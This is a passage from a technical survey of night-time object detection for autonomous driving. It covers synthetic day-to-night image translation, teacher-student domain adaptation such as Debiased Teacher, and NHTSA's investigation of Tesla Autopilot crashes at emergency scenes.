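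They tested SOLO by training a segmentation network on 800 labelled daytime images and 400 unlabelled night images from ACDC. The training method, HRDA, was the same each time, and only the program that made night versions of the daytime images changed. The competitors were CycleGAN (an adversarial network), ControlNet (a diffusion model) and Fourier domain adaptation (FDA), which only copies the coarsest patterns of brightness and colour from a real night image. These are the scores on ACDC's night test images, with a last column that leaves out trucks:

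| Night versions made by | mIoU, 19 classes | People | Traffic signs | Trucks | mIoU, 18 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.6 | 66.0 | 57.2 | 18.6 | 62.9 |
| CycleGAN | 62.2 | 66.3 | 58.0 | 43.1 | 63.2 |
| ControlNet | 59.7 | 64.0 | 57.9 | 56.0 | 59.9 |
| FDA | 63.4 | 67.6 | 61.0 | 42.5 | 64.5 |
| SOLO | 63.0 | 64.3 | 56.8 | 65.1 | 62.9 |

SOLO's whole gain of 2.4 points comes from trucks, which are probably rare in ACDC's night images. Without the truck class, SOLO scores the same as training without night versions, and it does slightly worse on people and signs. FDA scores best, even though it places no lamps and leaves daylight in the picture.

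Tzevelekakis and colleagues got more encouraging results from ablations, in which they removed parts of SOLO. Leaving out the noise and glare lowered performance by 1.5 points, and also leaving out the refinements to the 3D shape lowered it by another 1.2. This is some evidence from real night images that noise and glare in training images matter, although the two were only removed together. Choosing lamps at random made almost no difference compared with switching them all on in white, perhaps because having more lamps on made the objects easier to see.

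LightSim, an earlier system presented by Pun, Sun and colleagues in *Neural Lighting Simulation for Urban Scenes* (2023), starts from a whole recorded drive. It combines camera and lidar data into a 3D model with separate moving vehicles. It estimates the sky's light from several cameras, and the sun's position from GPS and the time of day. A renderer then draws the scene under a new sky, and a network produces the final picture from that drawing, the original image and maps of the shadows.

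LightSim raised a 3D detector's mAP from 32.1 to 36.6 when the detector was trained on city drives and tested on drives in a suburb with different light. Random colour changes raised it to 33.8, and matching each image's colours to those of another scene raised it to 35.1, so LightSim's 3D model added perhaps 1.5 points beyond colour matching. These results are not evidence about night driving. The added skies included a sunny and a cloudy one, and Pun and colleagues state that LightSim cannot handle street lamps, traffic lights or vehicle lights.

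Later work has mostly gone into better 3D models. *PAM-ToD* (2026) describes two related systems, FEGR and UrbanIR, that also recover shape, material, sun and sky from recorded drives, and can move the sun or simulate night. Many newer methods use Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as a cloud of small soft blobs and draws it quickly. Some give each blob a material so that a program can change the light falling on it, and at least one models lamps that light only part of a scene. *Nighttime Autonomous Driving Scene Reconstruction with Physically-Based Gaussian Splatting* applies the idea to drives recorded at night, which reproduces real night scenes more accurately but doesn't turn labelled daytime images into night ones.

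### Translation with adversarial networks

A *generative adversarial network* (GAN) learns what night looks like from example photographs, without a model of light. It consists of two networks trained against each other. The generator turns daytime images into night ones, and the discriminator learns to tell these from real night photographs. The day and night photographs don't have to show the same streets, so nobody has to collect matching pairs.

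Nothing in that contest keeps the street the same. CycleGAN, the best-known version, therefore adds a second generator F that turns night back into day, and penalises any difference after a round trip:

cycle loss = |F(G(x)) − x| + |G(F(n)) − n|

where x is a daytime image, n is a night image and the bars measure the difference between pixels. The penalty is less protective than it looks. F may be able to restore a pedestrian from a trace too faint for any detector to use. Alam and colleagues warn that a translator can satisfy the cycle loss and still change an object's outline or remove a small road user. Losses averaged over the whole image make this worse, because a distant pedestrian covers so few pixels that erasing them costs almost nothing.

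GANs also add lights where there are no lamps. A discriminator can easily use points of light to identify night images, so a generator can get its images classified as night by scattering red and white lights over the background. It may also leave the real lamps dark. Tzevelekakis and colleagues found red glows in odd places in CycleGAN's images, while the vehicle lights and traffic lights were off.

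Li, Tan and Tan (2026), in *Bridging Day and Night*, measured what this does to a detector. They trained it on 36,728 daytime images from BDD100K together with translated versions, then tested it on 3,929 real night images. This is a selection of their results, in AP:

| Training images | All classes | People | Cars | Traffic lights | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real day | 13.8 | 13.0 | 25.2 | 8.3 | 18.6 |
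| Real day + CycleGAN | 13.2 | 12.5 | 26.1 | 4.6 | 19.3 |
| Real day + InstructPix2Pix (diffusion) | 10.8 | 11.9 | 21.8 | 3.5 | 12.1 |
| Real day + MGUIT | 15.1 | 14.5 | 27.5 | 6.2 | 18.8 |
| Real day + Li and colleagues' method | 17.4 | 15.4 | 30.0 | 8.6 | 22.0 |
| Real night | 17.9 | 14.4 | 32.6 | 11.9 | 23.8 |

Five of the ten existing translators tested made the detector worse than training on daytime images alone. All ten lowered its score for traffic lights, most of them by a third or more. The likely reason is that the translators add false traffic lights to the images. These have no labels, so training treats them as background, and after thousands of such green and red dots the detector learns to ignore real lights too. MGUIT, the best of the ten overall, uses the labelled boxes to protect the objects inside them, but it does not control what appears outside.

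To discourage invented objects in the background, Li and colleagues gave the discriminator a second output that marks pixels resembling a labelled class, and penalised the generator wherever such pixels appeared outside a labelled box. They also stored the average internal features of each class and pushed the features of invented objects away from these averages. Without these two additions, their method scored 14.1 overall and 5.5 on traffic lights.

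The second output and the stored averages both depend on boxes that people drew on real night images. A developer who has those boxes can train the detector directly on the night images, which scored 17.9 against the method's 17.4. The method might still help when added to real night images, but Li and colleagues don't report that combination. Their detector beat the night-trained one on people, bicycles and riders, which may be because its training set was much larger.

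In *Enhancing nighttime vehicle detection with day-to-night style transfer and labeling-free augmentation*, Yang, Zhen and colleagues (2025) avoided the problem of missing headlamps by training their GAN on real daytime images and night scenes from the CARLA simulator, where the cars have their lights on. They worked with roadside cameras on rural roads. Real night images with human labels made up 44% of their final training set, and they compared the resulting detector with one that had no extra training, so the comparison can't show how much the translated images contributed.

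A plain CycleGAN can still help. In *Data Shift of Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2025), adding CycleGAN-generated images raised a small detector's night score for every mix of day and night images tested. Visible flaws in the generated images may have limited the gain.

### Translation with diffusion models

A *diffusion model* is trained to remove noise from images. It can then generate a new image by starting from noise and removing it in steps, guided by a text prompt or an existing picture. Because these models are trained on huge image collections, they can produce a convincing night street without being trained on the developer's own data, but they can just as easily change the pedestrians in the original picture.

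George, Khalid and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Illumination-Induced Domain Shift in Night-Time Pedestrian Detection for Intelligent Vehicles*, tried to prevent that. They adapted SDXL-Turbo, a model that produces an image in a single step, by training small add-on matrices and leaving its original weights alone. Four penalties guide the training:

total = semantic loss + 0.5 × detector loss + 0.1 × identity loss + 0.01 × adversarial loss

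The semantic loss compares patches of the day and night images using features from DINOv2, a general-purpose vision network. The detector loss applies a fixed pedestrian detector to the night image and grows if the detector no longer finds people inside the daytime boxes. The identity loss penalizes changes to images that already show night, and the adversarial loss favors images that resemble real night images.

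They translated 4,266 daytime images from EuroCity Persons, a pedestrian dataset from 12 countries, and used them to fine-tune two detectors that had learned from other daytime images. The table gives the log-average miss rate on real night images. This is the share of pedestrians missed, averaged over nine settings that allow between one false positive per 100 images and one per image. Lower is better in every column. The second column is another distance from real night images, measured with a detector's internal features instead of Inception's:

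| Images used for fine-tuning | FID | Distance in detector features | Pedestron, missed | YOLO26x, missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (daytime detector) | – | 34.8 (daytime images) | 20% | 19% |
| InstructPix2Pix | 64.1 | 31.8 | 37% | 29% |
| CycleGAN-Turbo | 38.4 | 37.4 | 21% | 21% |
| George and colleagues' method | 22.6 | 11.3 | 16% | 18% |
| The same without detector loss | 24.9 | 11.7 | 16% | 19.8% |
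| The same without identity loss | 27.4 | 12.0 | 17% | 21.9% |
| 4,000 real night images | – | – | 14% | 16% |

The translated images gave Pedestron two thirds of the improvement that real night images did, and YOLO26x one third. When George and colleagues added about 850 real night images, Pedestron matched the result from all 4,000. YOLO26x reached 17% with about 210.

The comparison with the other two translators is not entirely fair. George and colleagues ran both with default settings, without adapting them to the dataset, and InstructPix2Pix shrank the images to less than a third of their width, which by itself could ruin small pedestrians. The experiment also lacks a control fine-tuned on the same 4,266 images without translation, which matters because the original detectors had not been trained on those scenes. A second missing control is fine-tuning on the 850 real night images alone.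 Adding that many real images to InstructPix2Pix's poor pictures cut Pedestron's miss rate from 37% to 19%, so the real images may account for much of the improvement with the mixed sets.

Shapiro, Showgan and Mullick (2025), in *Bridging Clear and Adverse Driving Conditions*, combined simulation, diffusion and a GAN. They recorded drives in CARLA in clear daylight and replayed the same movements at night and in bad weather, which gave them exact pairs. A diffusion model made the simulated images look more like photographs. Because it tended to invent things, they blended its output D with the original simulated image S at each pixel:

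blend = w·D + (1 − w)·S

with a low weight w for classes that the diffusion model drew badly, such as cyclists. The GAN learned from these pairs, plus 10% real daytime images, and then translated real daytime images from ACDC.

The reported 4.62% improvement in night segmentation is relative, as mIoU rose 2.67 points, from 57.8 to 60.5. Training that included real images of night and bad weather reached 62.1. Simple edits to brightness, colour and blur reached 60.6 without any simulator, diffusion model or GAN. The final training set also contained images with those simple edits, so the elaborate part of the pipeline seems to have added nothing at night. It did help in clear weather, where the full pipeline raised the score by more than three points and simple edits alone slightly lowered it.

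Their detection ablations support the same conclusion. A GAN trained on plain simulated pairs scored 22.05 AP at night, and simple edits scored 22.00. Adding diffusion lowered the score to 21.45 with one model and 20.84 with another. Training that included real night and bad-weather images reached 25.59.

### Driving world models

A *driving world model* generates videos of traffic and can continue or alter a scene beyond what was recorded. Developers can use one to make training data by choosing the labels first and generating video to match. *Cosmos-Drive-Dreams* (2025), a pipeline built on NVIDIA's Cosmos video models, takes as input a road map and 3D boxes for the vehicles and people. A language model rewrites the scene's description for another time of day or other weather, and the video model generates the scene around the boxes. Another model then discards about 3% of the clips for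 obvious flaws.

The paper includes night results for two tasks on Waymo Open and on RDS-HQ, another collection of drives. Lane detection uses the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. The object scores are a form of AP that tolerates some error in distance. Each figure for generated video is the better of two mixing ratios:

| Task and training data | Real only, night | Simple edits, night | Generated video, night | Gain over real, night | Gain over real, all conditions |
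|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lanes, Waymo Open | 0.402 | 0.412 | 0.455 | 0.053 | 0.023 |
| Lanes, RDS-HQ, 2,000 clips | 0.547 | 0.563 | 0.581 | 0.034 | 0.034 |
| 3D objects, Waymo Open | 0.580 | – | 0.599 | 0.019 | 0.009 |
| 3D objects, RDS-HQ, 2,000 clips | 0.285 | – | 0.321 | 0.036 | 0.038 |
| 3D objects, RDS-HQ, 20,000 clips | 0.448 | – | 0.478 | 0.030 | 0.030 |

The lane results are the best evidence here that generated images can work better than simple edits at night. On Waymo Open, the gain at night was about twice the overall gain, as expected if the night videos were responsible, but that test set has only 144 clips across all conditions. On RDS-HQ, the night gain was no larger than the overall gain, so greater variety of any kind might explain the improvement.

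In *Rethinking Driving World Model as Synthetic Data Generator for Perception Tasks*, Zeng, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out that earlier studies usually trained detectors on generated data and then on real data, which doubled the training compared with the real-only baseline. When they doubled the baseline's training too, its mAP on nuScenes rose from 34.5 to 38.4. Detectors trained with data from one of five earlier world models scored between 35.4 and 38.1. Zeng and colleagues' own method, which inserts 3D objects into real videos, reached 38.7, 0.3 points above the longer-trained baseline. These scores cover all lighting conditions.

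At the higher mixing ratio in *Cosmos-Drive-Dreams*, each pass through the data includes as many generated clips as real ones. If all the real clips stay in, the detector trains on twice as many clips as the baseline. The lane tests control for this difference by also testing simple edits at the same ratios, but the object tests include no such comparison.

Newer models are designed for more than image quality. *HelloWorld* (2026), which describes a two-billion-parameter model, argues that a practical world model must also let users deliberately alter the scene and generate it efficiently. For night perception, the useful test would be to compare detectors on real night drives after equal training, one using the model's images and the other using simple edits of daytime images.

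### Whether realistic images train better detectors

The experiments only weakly support the idea that more realistic night images train better detectors. SOLO's images look much more like night than FDA's, but FDA gave the better segmentation score. Shapiro and colleagues used diffusion to make simulated images look more like photographs, which lowered their detection scores.

As with simulated images, distance measures such as FID do not reliably predict how useful the images are for training. In George and colleagues' results, removing the identity loss gave images with an FID of 27.4, much closer to real night than CycleGAN-Turbo's 38.4, but YOLO26x missed slightly more pedestrians after training on them. Measured by distance in detector features, InstructPix2Pix's images were closer to real night than CycleGAN-Turbo's, but they did far more harm to both detectors. By the same measure,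 CycleGAN-Turbo's images were further from real night than the unaltered daytime images.

Realism can still help. George and colleagues' full method produced the images closest to real night by both measures, and the best detectors were trained on them. SOLO's noise and glare also helped. These results suggest that realism helps when it adds effects the detector will encounter on the road, and only if the conversion preserves the objects in the image.

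Any new method should therefore at least be compared with simple edits, which take almost no effort and don't move or erase people in the image. Of the methods above, only LightSim, Shapiro and colleagues' pipeline and, in its lane tests, *Cosmos-Drive-Dreams* were compared this way.

### Labels for people whom nobody could see

Even a perfect translation from day to night can leave an image with a wrong label. For example, a daytime image might show a pedestrian in a dark coat 80 metres ahead on a country road, marked with a box. At night, the pedestrian would be beyond the reach of low beams. If the remaining light is 0.01 lux, a camera that collects 10 electrons per pixel at 1 lux would collect 0.1 electrons per pixel, with a read noise of 5 electrons. Summed over 1,000 pixels, the signal would be 100 electrons and the noise about 158. An accurate night image would therefore contain no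 usable trace of the pedestrian, but the box would still mark a person there.

As with a simulator's labels, training then rewards guessing. The detector might learn that people tend to stand at crossings and kerbs, and report people in dark places where it has no visual evidence of them, which would cause false braking. In segmentation, the daytime labels include exact borders through areas that are uniformly black. Tzevelekakis and colleagues suspect this is why SOLO performed worse than FDA, whose images are brighter. They could test this by brightening SOLO's images and repeating the experiment.

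George and colleagues' detector loss can cause the opposite error. It penalises any image in which the fixed detector can't find the labelled pedestrians, so training can push the generator to keep them visible however dark the scene should be. The labels then fit the images, but the training set may contain too few barely visible pedestrians, which are the examples a detector most needs.

Physical relighting offers a solution that the learned methods lack. The renderer calculates how much light reaches each pixel before it adds noise, so developers could use those values to estimate whether an object stands out from its surroundings. They could then mark objects below some contrast limit as "ignore", so that training neither rewards nor penalizes detecting them. Deleting the boxes would be worse, because the detector would learn to treat faint people as background.

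To set the limit, developers need to know how detection worsens as light decreases. Pais, Faccio and Clausen (2026), in *Making the Discrete Continuous*, generate low-light versions of raw sensor data, before any image processing, with noise that matches the camera's own. A person detector scored similarly on these and on real low-light images, so developers can use the generated images to measure its performance at light levels for which they have few real ones. The limit would apply only to that camera and exposure. Developers of a car with a more sensitive sensor would need to keep some labels that developers of another car should ignore.

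## Adapting a daytime detector with unlabelled night images

A fleet of cars can record tens of thousands of night images in a few evenings, but labelling them takes far longer. *Unsupervised domain adaptation* is meant to avoid the need for night labels. Developers train one detector on both labelled daytime images (the source data) and unlabelled night images (the target data). Unlike most generated night images, the target images show real headlamp beams, noise and reflections, but they have no labels showing where the objects are.

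Older methods train the detector until its internal features no longer indicate whether an image shows day or night, which reduces the distance term in the Ben-David bound. This training can also suppress features that are useful only at night. Most recent methods instead use a model to label the night images.

### How a teacher's misses confirm themselves

These methods use two copies of the same network, called the teacher and the student. In a first stage, known as burn-in, the student learns from the labelled daytime images and the teacher starts as a copy of it. Training then repeats four steps:

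1. The teacher draws boxes on an unlabelled night image.
2. A filter keeps the boxes above a confidence threshold as pseudo-labels.
3. The student trains on the image as if people had drawn those boxes.
4. The teacher's weights move slightly towards the student's.

The last step is a moving average:

θ_teacher ← φ · θ_teacher + (1 − φ) · θ_student

Here θ stands for all the weights of a network, and φ is just below 1. At φ = 0.9996, a common setting, the teacher would need about 1,700 steps to move halfway to the student's weights if those weights stayed fixed. Averaging smooths out random fluctuations in the student's weights, so the teacher is usually more accurate than the student. *UniDA3D* (2026) applies the same formula to 3D detection at night.

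Averaging does not remove an error that the student makes every time. Detector training treats any part of an image without a box as background, so if the teacher misses a pedestrian in the dark, the student learns that similar shapes are background. Averaging the student's weights into the teacher's then makes the teacher less likely to detect the next pedestrian in the dark, a problem researchers call *confirmation bias*.

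The following numbers are invented. Suppose the night images contain 100 pedestrians, 60 under street lamps and 40 in the dark:

| Round | Lit pedestrians labelled | Dark pedestrians labelled | All labelled | Dark pedestrians treated as background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54 of 60 | 8 of 40 | 62 | 32 |
| 2 | 57 of 60 | 4 of 40 | 61 | 36 |
| 3 | 58 of 60 | 2 of 40 | 60 | 38 |

In the first round, training treats four out of five pedestrians in the dark as background, so the student's confidence scores for them fall and fewer pass the threshold in the next round. Detection in the dark drops by three quarters, but overall detection hardly changes. Every pseudo-label in the example is correct, so inspecting the boxes would not reveal the problem.

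Before adaptation, daytime detectors tend to err by missing objects. In *VFM4SDG*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) applied increasingly strong artificial weather and lighting changes to 2,000 images. The detector missed more and more objects, but it rarely confused one class with another and continued to produce few false positives.

Lowering the confidence threshold would recover some missed objects but also let in more false boxes, a trade-off that *FogTTA* (2026) describes for fog. *Adapt, Label, Distill* (2026) uses SAM 3, a large pretrained vision model, as the teacher and first trains it on a few labelled images from the target conditions. The method then keeps low-confidence detections as "uncertain" instead of immediately treating them as background. This can help when the teacher detected a pedestrian with low confidence, but not when it missed the pedestrian altogether.

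### How Debiased Teacher works

Cui, Li and colleagues made three changes to the basic scheme in *Debiased Teacher for Day-to-Night Domain Adaptive Object Detection* (ICCV 2025).

They first use simple physics to make the daytime images look more like night ones. They multiply the brightness by a random factor centred on 0.1, convert the result to approximate raw sensor values, and add photon noise and read noise. They then add a lens flare from a bank of 7,000 simulated ones, shifting, rotating and scaling it at random. The flare does not have to line up with a lamp, and the scene keeps its daytime shadows. Even so, this worked better than using night images generated by a diffusion model or a GAN, which lowered the score on BDD100K by 3.6 and 6.0 points respectively.

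Next, the program mixes objects across the two sets. It cuts labelled objects out of the darkened daytime images and pastes them into real night images at the same position, and does the reverse with pseudo-labelled night objects. The student therefore sees some correctly labelled objects against real night backgrounds. The program favours rare classes, pasting an object of class i with a probability proportional to

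(1 − r_i)⁴

where r_i is the share of all objects that belong to class i. If cars made up 60% of the objects and bicycles 2%, the program would be 36 times as likely to paste a given bicycle as a given car.

The third change, calibration, is aimed at confirmation bias. Each class gets its own confidence threshold:

δ_i = 0.8 + 0.8 × softmax(c)_i, kept between 0.8 and 0.95

Here c_i is the teacher's average confidence when it correctly detects class i in the darkened daytime images, where the true labels are known. The softmax function turns these averages into shares that add up to 1. With nine classes the average share is 1/9, so a typical threshold is about 0.89. The thresholds can differ only slightly between classes. A class with an average confidence of 0.9 gets a threshold about 0.03 higher than a class with 0.6.

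The program also keeps a box with a confidence between 0.5 and the threshold if the student predicts the same class in nearly the same place. This rule addresses missed objects more directly, but the agreement is weak evidence because the teacher is an average of the student's earlier versions, and the two will often make the same mistakes. Boxes below 0.5 are still discarded, so a poorly lit pedestrian detected with a confidence of 0.3 is treated as background.

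### Scores on three benchmarks

Cui and colleagues used the same detector design, Faster R-CNN, throughout. They tested it on BDD100K, on the simulated SHIFT dataset and on TDND, which includes heavy rain and snow. BDD100K provided 36,728 labelled daytime images, 27,971 unlabelled night images and 3,929 night images for testing. TDND provided only 1,916 daytime images and 7,663 night ones. These are the night scores, in mAP at an overlap of 0.5:

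| Training | BDD100K | SHIFT | TDND |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled day images only | 45.6 | 41.6 | 30.2 |
| Baseline without the three changes | 45.8 | 47.6 | 34.5 |
| + darkening, noise and flare | 48.9 | 50.2 | 38.7 |
| + mixing, all classes treated alike | 48.1 | 49.5 | 37.6 |
| + mixing that favours rare classes | 50.3 | 52.3 | 44.8 |
| + calibration (full method) | 50.9 | 52.8 | 46.7 |
| Labelled night images only | 51.4 | 47.0 | 38.2 |

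The BDD100K figures given here for day-only and night-only training, 45.6 and 51.4, differ from the published 41.1 and 46.2. The published figures are the sum of nine class scores divided by ten, probably because BDD100K has a tenth class, trains, that almost never appears. The figures here are the same sums divided by nine. With this correction, Debiased Teacher roughly matches a detector trained on labelled night images, whereas the published figures put it 4.7 points ahead.

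The correction also changes the results for the competing methods. Cui and colleagues ran three other adaptation methods on BDD100K, SADA, MIC and SOCCER, which scored 39.4, 39.8 and 44.0, all worse than the daytime detector without adaptation. In the same runs, ISP-Teacher came closest to Debiased Teacher, with 49.2. But the results originally reported for ISP-Teacher and another competitor, CoS, come to about 54 and 55 when divided by nine, above Debiased Teacher. Those experiments used 5,000 more night images and a different test set, so the ranking is uncertain.

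On BDD100K, the baseline scored only 0.2 points higher than training on daytime images alone. Adding darkening, noise and flare to the baseline raised scores by 2.6 to 4.2 points across the three benchmarks. Mixing lowered the scores unless it favoured rare classes.

Calibration added only 0.6, 0.5 and 1.9 points, partly because it was the last change added. Without any mixing, it raised the TDND score by 4.7 points, so calibration and mixing seem to fix some of the same errors. It is less clear whether calibration recovers missed objects, because the supplement to *Debiased Teacher* reports a 4% fall in an error rate of the pseudo-labels but calls it a false positive rate in one place and a false negative rate in another.

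### How much of the gap remains

On SHIFT and TDND, Debiased Teacher beat the detector trained on labelled night images by 5.8 and 8.5 points. That detector is therefore not an upper limit, although Cui and colleagues call it the "oracle". It was trained without daytime images, artificial flare or pasted objects. A fairer reference would be trained on labelled day and night images with the same darkening and mixing as Debiased Teacher, but they don't report one.

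On BDD100K the averages are nearly equal, but the class scores are not:

| Class | Day labels only | Debiased Teacher | Night labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 50.0 | 52.8 | 52.1 |
| Riders | 28.9 | 35.7 | 35.0 |
| Cars | 66.6 | 63.2 | 73.6 |
| Trucks | 47.8 | 54.8 | 53.5 |
| Buses | 47.5 | 50.2 | 54.8 |
| Motorcycles | 32.8 | 45.7 | 36.0 |
| Bicycles | 39.5 | 46.0 | 41.8 |
| Traffic lights | 41.0 | 45.8 | 52.2 |
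| Traffic signs | 56.5 | 68.0 | 63.3 |

Adaptation made the detector worse at finding cars and left it more than ten points behind the night-trained detector. Favouring rare classes may be the cause, since ISP-Teacher and CoS both improved car detection. Cars are far more common than motorcycles, so a detector can gain mAP and still miss more objects in total.

Night labels improved the score for people by only 2.1 points, compared with 7.0 for cars. This may be because many of the remaining pedestrians are too dark or too small for any training to help.

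Labelling some night images is a serious alternative to adaptation. In *Data Shift of Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, a small detector trained on 40,000 daytime images scored 31.8 at night. Replacing 5,000 of those images with labelled night ones raised the score to 41.9, and replacing 20,000 raised it to 45.5, so the first 5,000 accounted for almost three quarters of the larger gain. A developer with 28,000 unlabelled night images could label a fifth of them instead of adapting the detector, and the Debiased Teacher experiments do not show which approach would work better.

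### Training without any night images

*Single-domain generalisation* uses no target data, not even unlabelled images. The detector learns from one condition, usually clear daylight, and must work in others. This would be valuable for conditions that nobody thought to record. The usual benchmark has seven classes and 19,395 daytime training images, and its tests include 26,158 images of clear nights and 2,494 of rainy nights.

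*Simulating Distribution Dynamics* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a procedure that is not specific to darkness. It alters the network's internal features instead of the images, blurring the features and adding noise in eight steps to imitate a gradual change of conditions. A second network learns from this sequence how to adjust the detector's filters.

Newer methods build on large pretrained vision models. Zhang, Han and colleagues added DINOv3, a successor to DINOv2, to a detector called Co-DETR. They train the detector to match DINOv3's pattern of similarities between parts of an image, so that a dim pedestrian stays distinct from the wall behind. After training, DINOv3 also runs alongside the detector and supplies it with features.

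*GIFT* (2026) uses DINOv2 itself as the main part of the detector. Ordinary fine-tuning on daytime images can distort what the large model has learned, so GIFT restricts the changes to its weights. It builds them from reflections:

H = I − 2vvᵀ

where I is the identity matrix and v is a vector of length 1 that the training adjusts. A reflection preserves the lengths of the weight vectors and the angles between them. GIFT combines six reflections in each adjusted layer, then allows some rescaling so that the detector can adapt to its task.

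| Detector | Day | Clear night | Rainy night | Loss from day to clear night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 48.1 | 34.4 | 12.4 | 28% |
| Zhang, Li and colleagues, ResNet-101 | 58.4 | 43.1 | 24.3 | 26% |
| Zhang, Li and colleagues, Swin-T | 64.2 | 53.1 | 33.4 | 17% |
| Co-DETR | 68.1 | 50.4 | 18.3 | 26% |
| Co-DETR with DINOv3 | 71.0 | 56.1 | 29.0 | 21% |
| Detector on unchanged DINOv2 | 71.2 | 59.5 | 42.6 | 16% |
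| GIFT | 76.0 | 63.3 | 49.9 | 17% |

ResNet-101 and Swin-T are the networks that extract features from the image. Switching from ResNet-101 to Swin-T improved clear-night scores more than the whole method of Zhang, Li and colleagues did with ResNet-101. The choice of pretrained model matters even more. With the large pretrained model left unchanged, a detector scored 59.5 on clear nights with DINOv2, 52.9 with the original SAM and 38.8 with EVA02. GIFT's fine-tuning added 3.8 points to the DINOv2 score.

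The driving data used to train these detectors contained no night images, but the pretrained models learned from huge image collections that almost certainly include night photographs. Their success is therefore better evidence for the value of broad training data than for generalising from daylight alone. Their scores are also not comparable with those of Debiased Teacher, which come from different detectors, classes and test images. A useful experiment would be to adapt a DINOv2 detector with unlabelled night images and measure how much its scores improve.

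Slow processing is a practical obstacle. Adding DINOv3 slowed Co-DETR from 10.5 images a second to 4 on a data-centre processor. At 4 images a second, a car moving at 60 km/h travels about four metres between images, so it would travel more than eight metres while waiting for detections in three consecutive images. *RT-SDGOD* (2026) uses real-time detectors, and its method improved them by 5.5 points on rainy nights but only 1.6 on clear ones.

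### Whether a higher mAP makes a car safer

A detector can have a higher mAP and still be worse at detecting people. *Beyond Boundaries* (2025) adapts detectors without access to the original daytime data, with help from Grounding DINO, a large model that finds objects from a text description. On ACDC's night images, the adapted detector scored 30.2 mAP, compared with 27.9 for Grounding DINO alone. But the adapted detector scored lower on people (33.2 compared with 42.3) and cars (55.8 compared with 61.5). Its gains on trucks, riders, motorcycles and bicycles outweighed both losses. Grounding DINO alone might well be the better choice for emergency braking, despite its lower mAP.

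Overall accuracy can also improve with little gain for pedestrians. Adding DINOv3 to Co-DETR raised mAP on clear nights by 5.7 points, but the gain was 10.4 points for motorcycles, 8.7 for trucks and only 1.6 for people. Most of the objects that the improved detector still missed in bad conditions were small, distant or partly hidden. *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026) includes a night image in which a detector finds a nearby vehicle but misses pedestrians and buses around it, though this is only one example.

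None of these studies reports detection by distance in metres, but object size is a rough substitute. Researchers usually call an object small if it covers less than 32 × 32 pixels. For a camera with 1,600 pixels across a 70-degree view, a person 1.7 metres tall and half a metre wide is small beyond about 33 metres. A car at 80 km/h needs 42 metres to stop, under the braking assumptions used earlier for pedestrian AEB, so to stop before reaching a pedestrian it must detect them while they are still a small object.

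Debiased Teacher is weakest on small objects. On BDD100K, it led its competitors by 3 points on large objects but trailed CoS and ISP-Teacher on small ones. On SHIFT at night, its AP was 80.2 for large objects and 13.0 for small ones. Darkness accounts for only part of that difference, because small objects are hard to detect by day too.

Daytime accuracy may also suffer. Cui and colleagues give no daytime scores for the adapted detector, and their pseudo-code trains the student only on darkened versions of the daytime images. The single-domain methods do report daytime scores, which rose along with the night scores. A carmaker could keep separate detectors for day and night, but the car would have to choose the right one at dusk and at every tunnel entrance.

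## Flashing emergency lights and flickering LEDs

Artificial lights can cause perception failures even where there is enough light to see by. The flashing lights on a police car repeatedly change how the car looks to a camera. Concern about this problem grew out of a series of Tesla crashes. LED traffic lights switch on and off too fast for people to notice, so a camera may record a lit one as dark.

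### Tesla crashes at emergency scenes

In August 2021, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation (PE21020) into Teslas that had hit vehicles at scenes where emergency crews were working. NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2021) lists eleven crashes since January 2018, with 17 injuries and one death. All the cars had been using either Autopilot, which steers and controls speed while the driver supervises, or its cruise control alone. Most of the crashes happened after dark, though NHTSA gives no exact number. The crews had marked the scenes with vehicle lights, flares, an illuminated arrow board and cones.

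The regulator asked Tesla how its cars detect flashing lights, flares and reflective vests, and how they respond in low light, according to Associated Press' *U.S. asks Tesla how Autopilot responds to emergency vehicles*. The regulator later asked about software updates that Tesla had intended to improve detection of emergency lights in the dark. Tesla evidently thought detection could be better, but that doesn't show that the lights caused any of the crashes.

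In June 2022, the investigation became an engineering analysis, EA22002. NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022) covers sixteen crashes, after investigators added six and removed one in which the parked vehicle had no lights on. Collision warnings sounded just before impact in most of them, and automatic emergency braking (AEB) intervened in about half. Many of the cars therefore detected an obstacle, but too late to avoid hitting it.

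Lamps are only one possible reason for that. Driver-assistance systems also often ignore stationary radar echoes at high speed, because signs and bridges produce them too. The large share of crashes after dark is weak evidence that the lamps are a cause unless we know how often Teslas on Autopilot pass such scenes by day and by night.

### How much was inattention

The drivers had time to react. In the crashes with video, the scene would have been visible for an average of eight seconds before impact, which is about 240 metres at 110 km/h. In the eleven crashes with enough data, all the drivers had their hands on the wheel, but none took evasive action between two and five seconds before impact. Nine of the eleven cars gave no alert about the driver's engagement until the last minute before impact, so a driver could evidently satisfy Autopilot's checks without watching the road.

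NHTSA closed the case in April 2024 after reviewing 956 crashes. Its *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) excludes 489 of them for reasons such as insufficient data or another driver being at fault. In 211 of the remaining 467, the front of the Tesla hit something in its path. Those 211 include the crashes at emergency scenes, but NHTSA doesn't count these separately.

NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) reports how long the hazard was visible in 109 of the frontal crashes. In 59 of them, it was visible for five seconds or more. Among 135 incidents with data on the driver's response, 82% of drivers did not brake or braked only in the last second.

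The defect NHTSA identified was that Autopilot did too little to keep drivers attentive. Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars in December 2023 to improve the warnings and make it clearer which functions were on. NHTSA also described severe crashes in which an inattentive driver met a situation beyond Autopilot's ability to detect objects or plan a path. But it did not report how often detection had failed, or whether flashing lights had contributed.

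The recall therefore addressed driver supervision and left open whether the cameras work reliably around emergency lights. By January 2026, Tesla had updated about 99% of the cars, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). In a 2024 follow-up inquiry into whether the remedy worked, NHTSA counted 20 crashes of updated cars, nine of them frontal. Without knowing how far those cars were driven, we can't tell from that count whether the risk fell.

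### How emergency lamps disturb a detector

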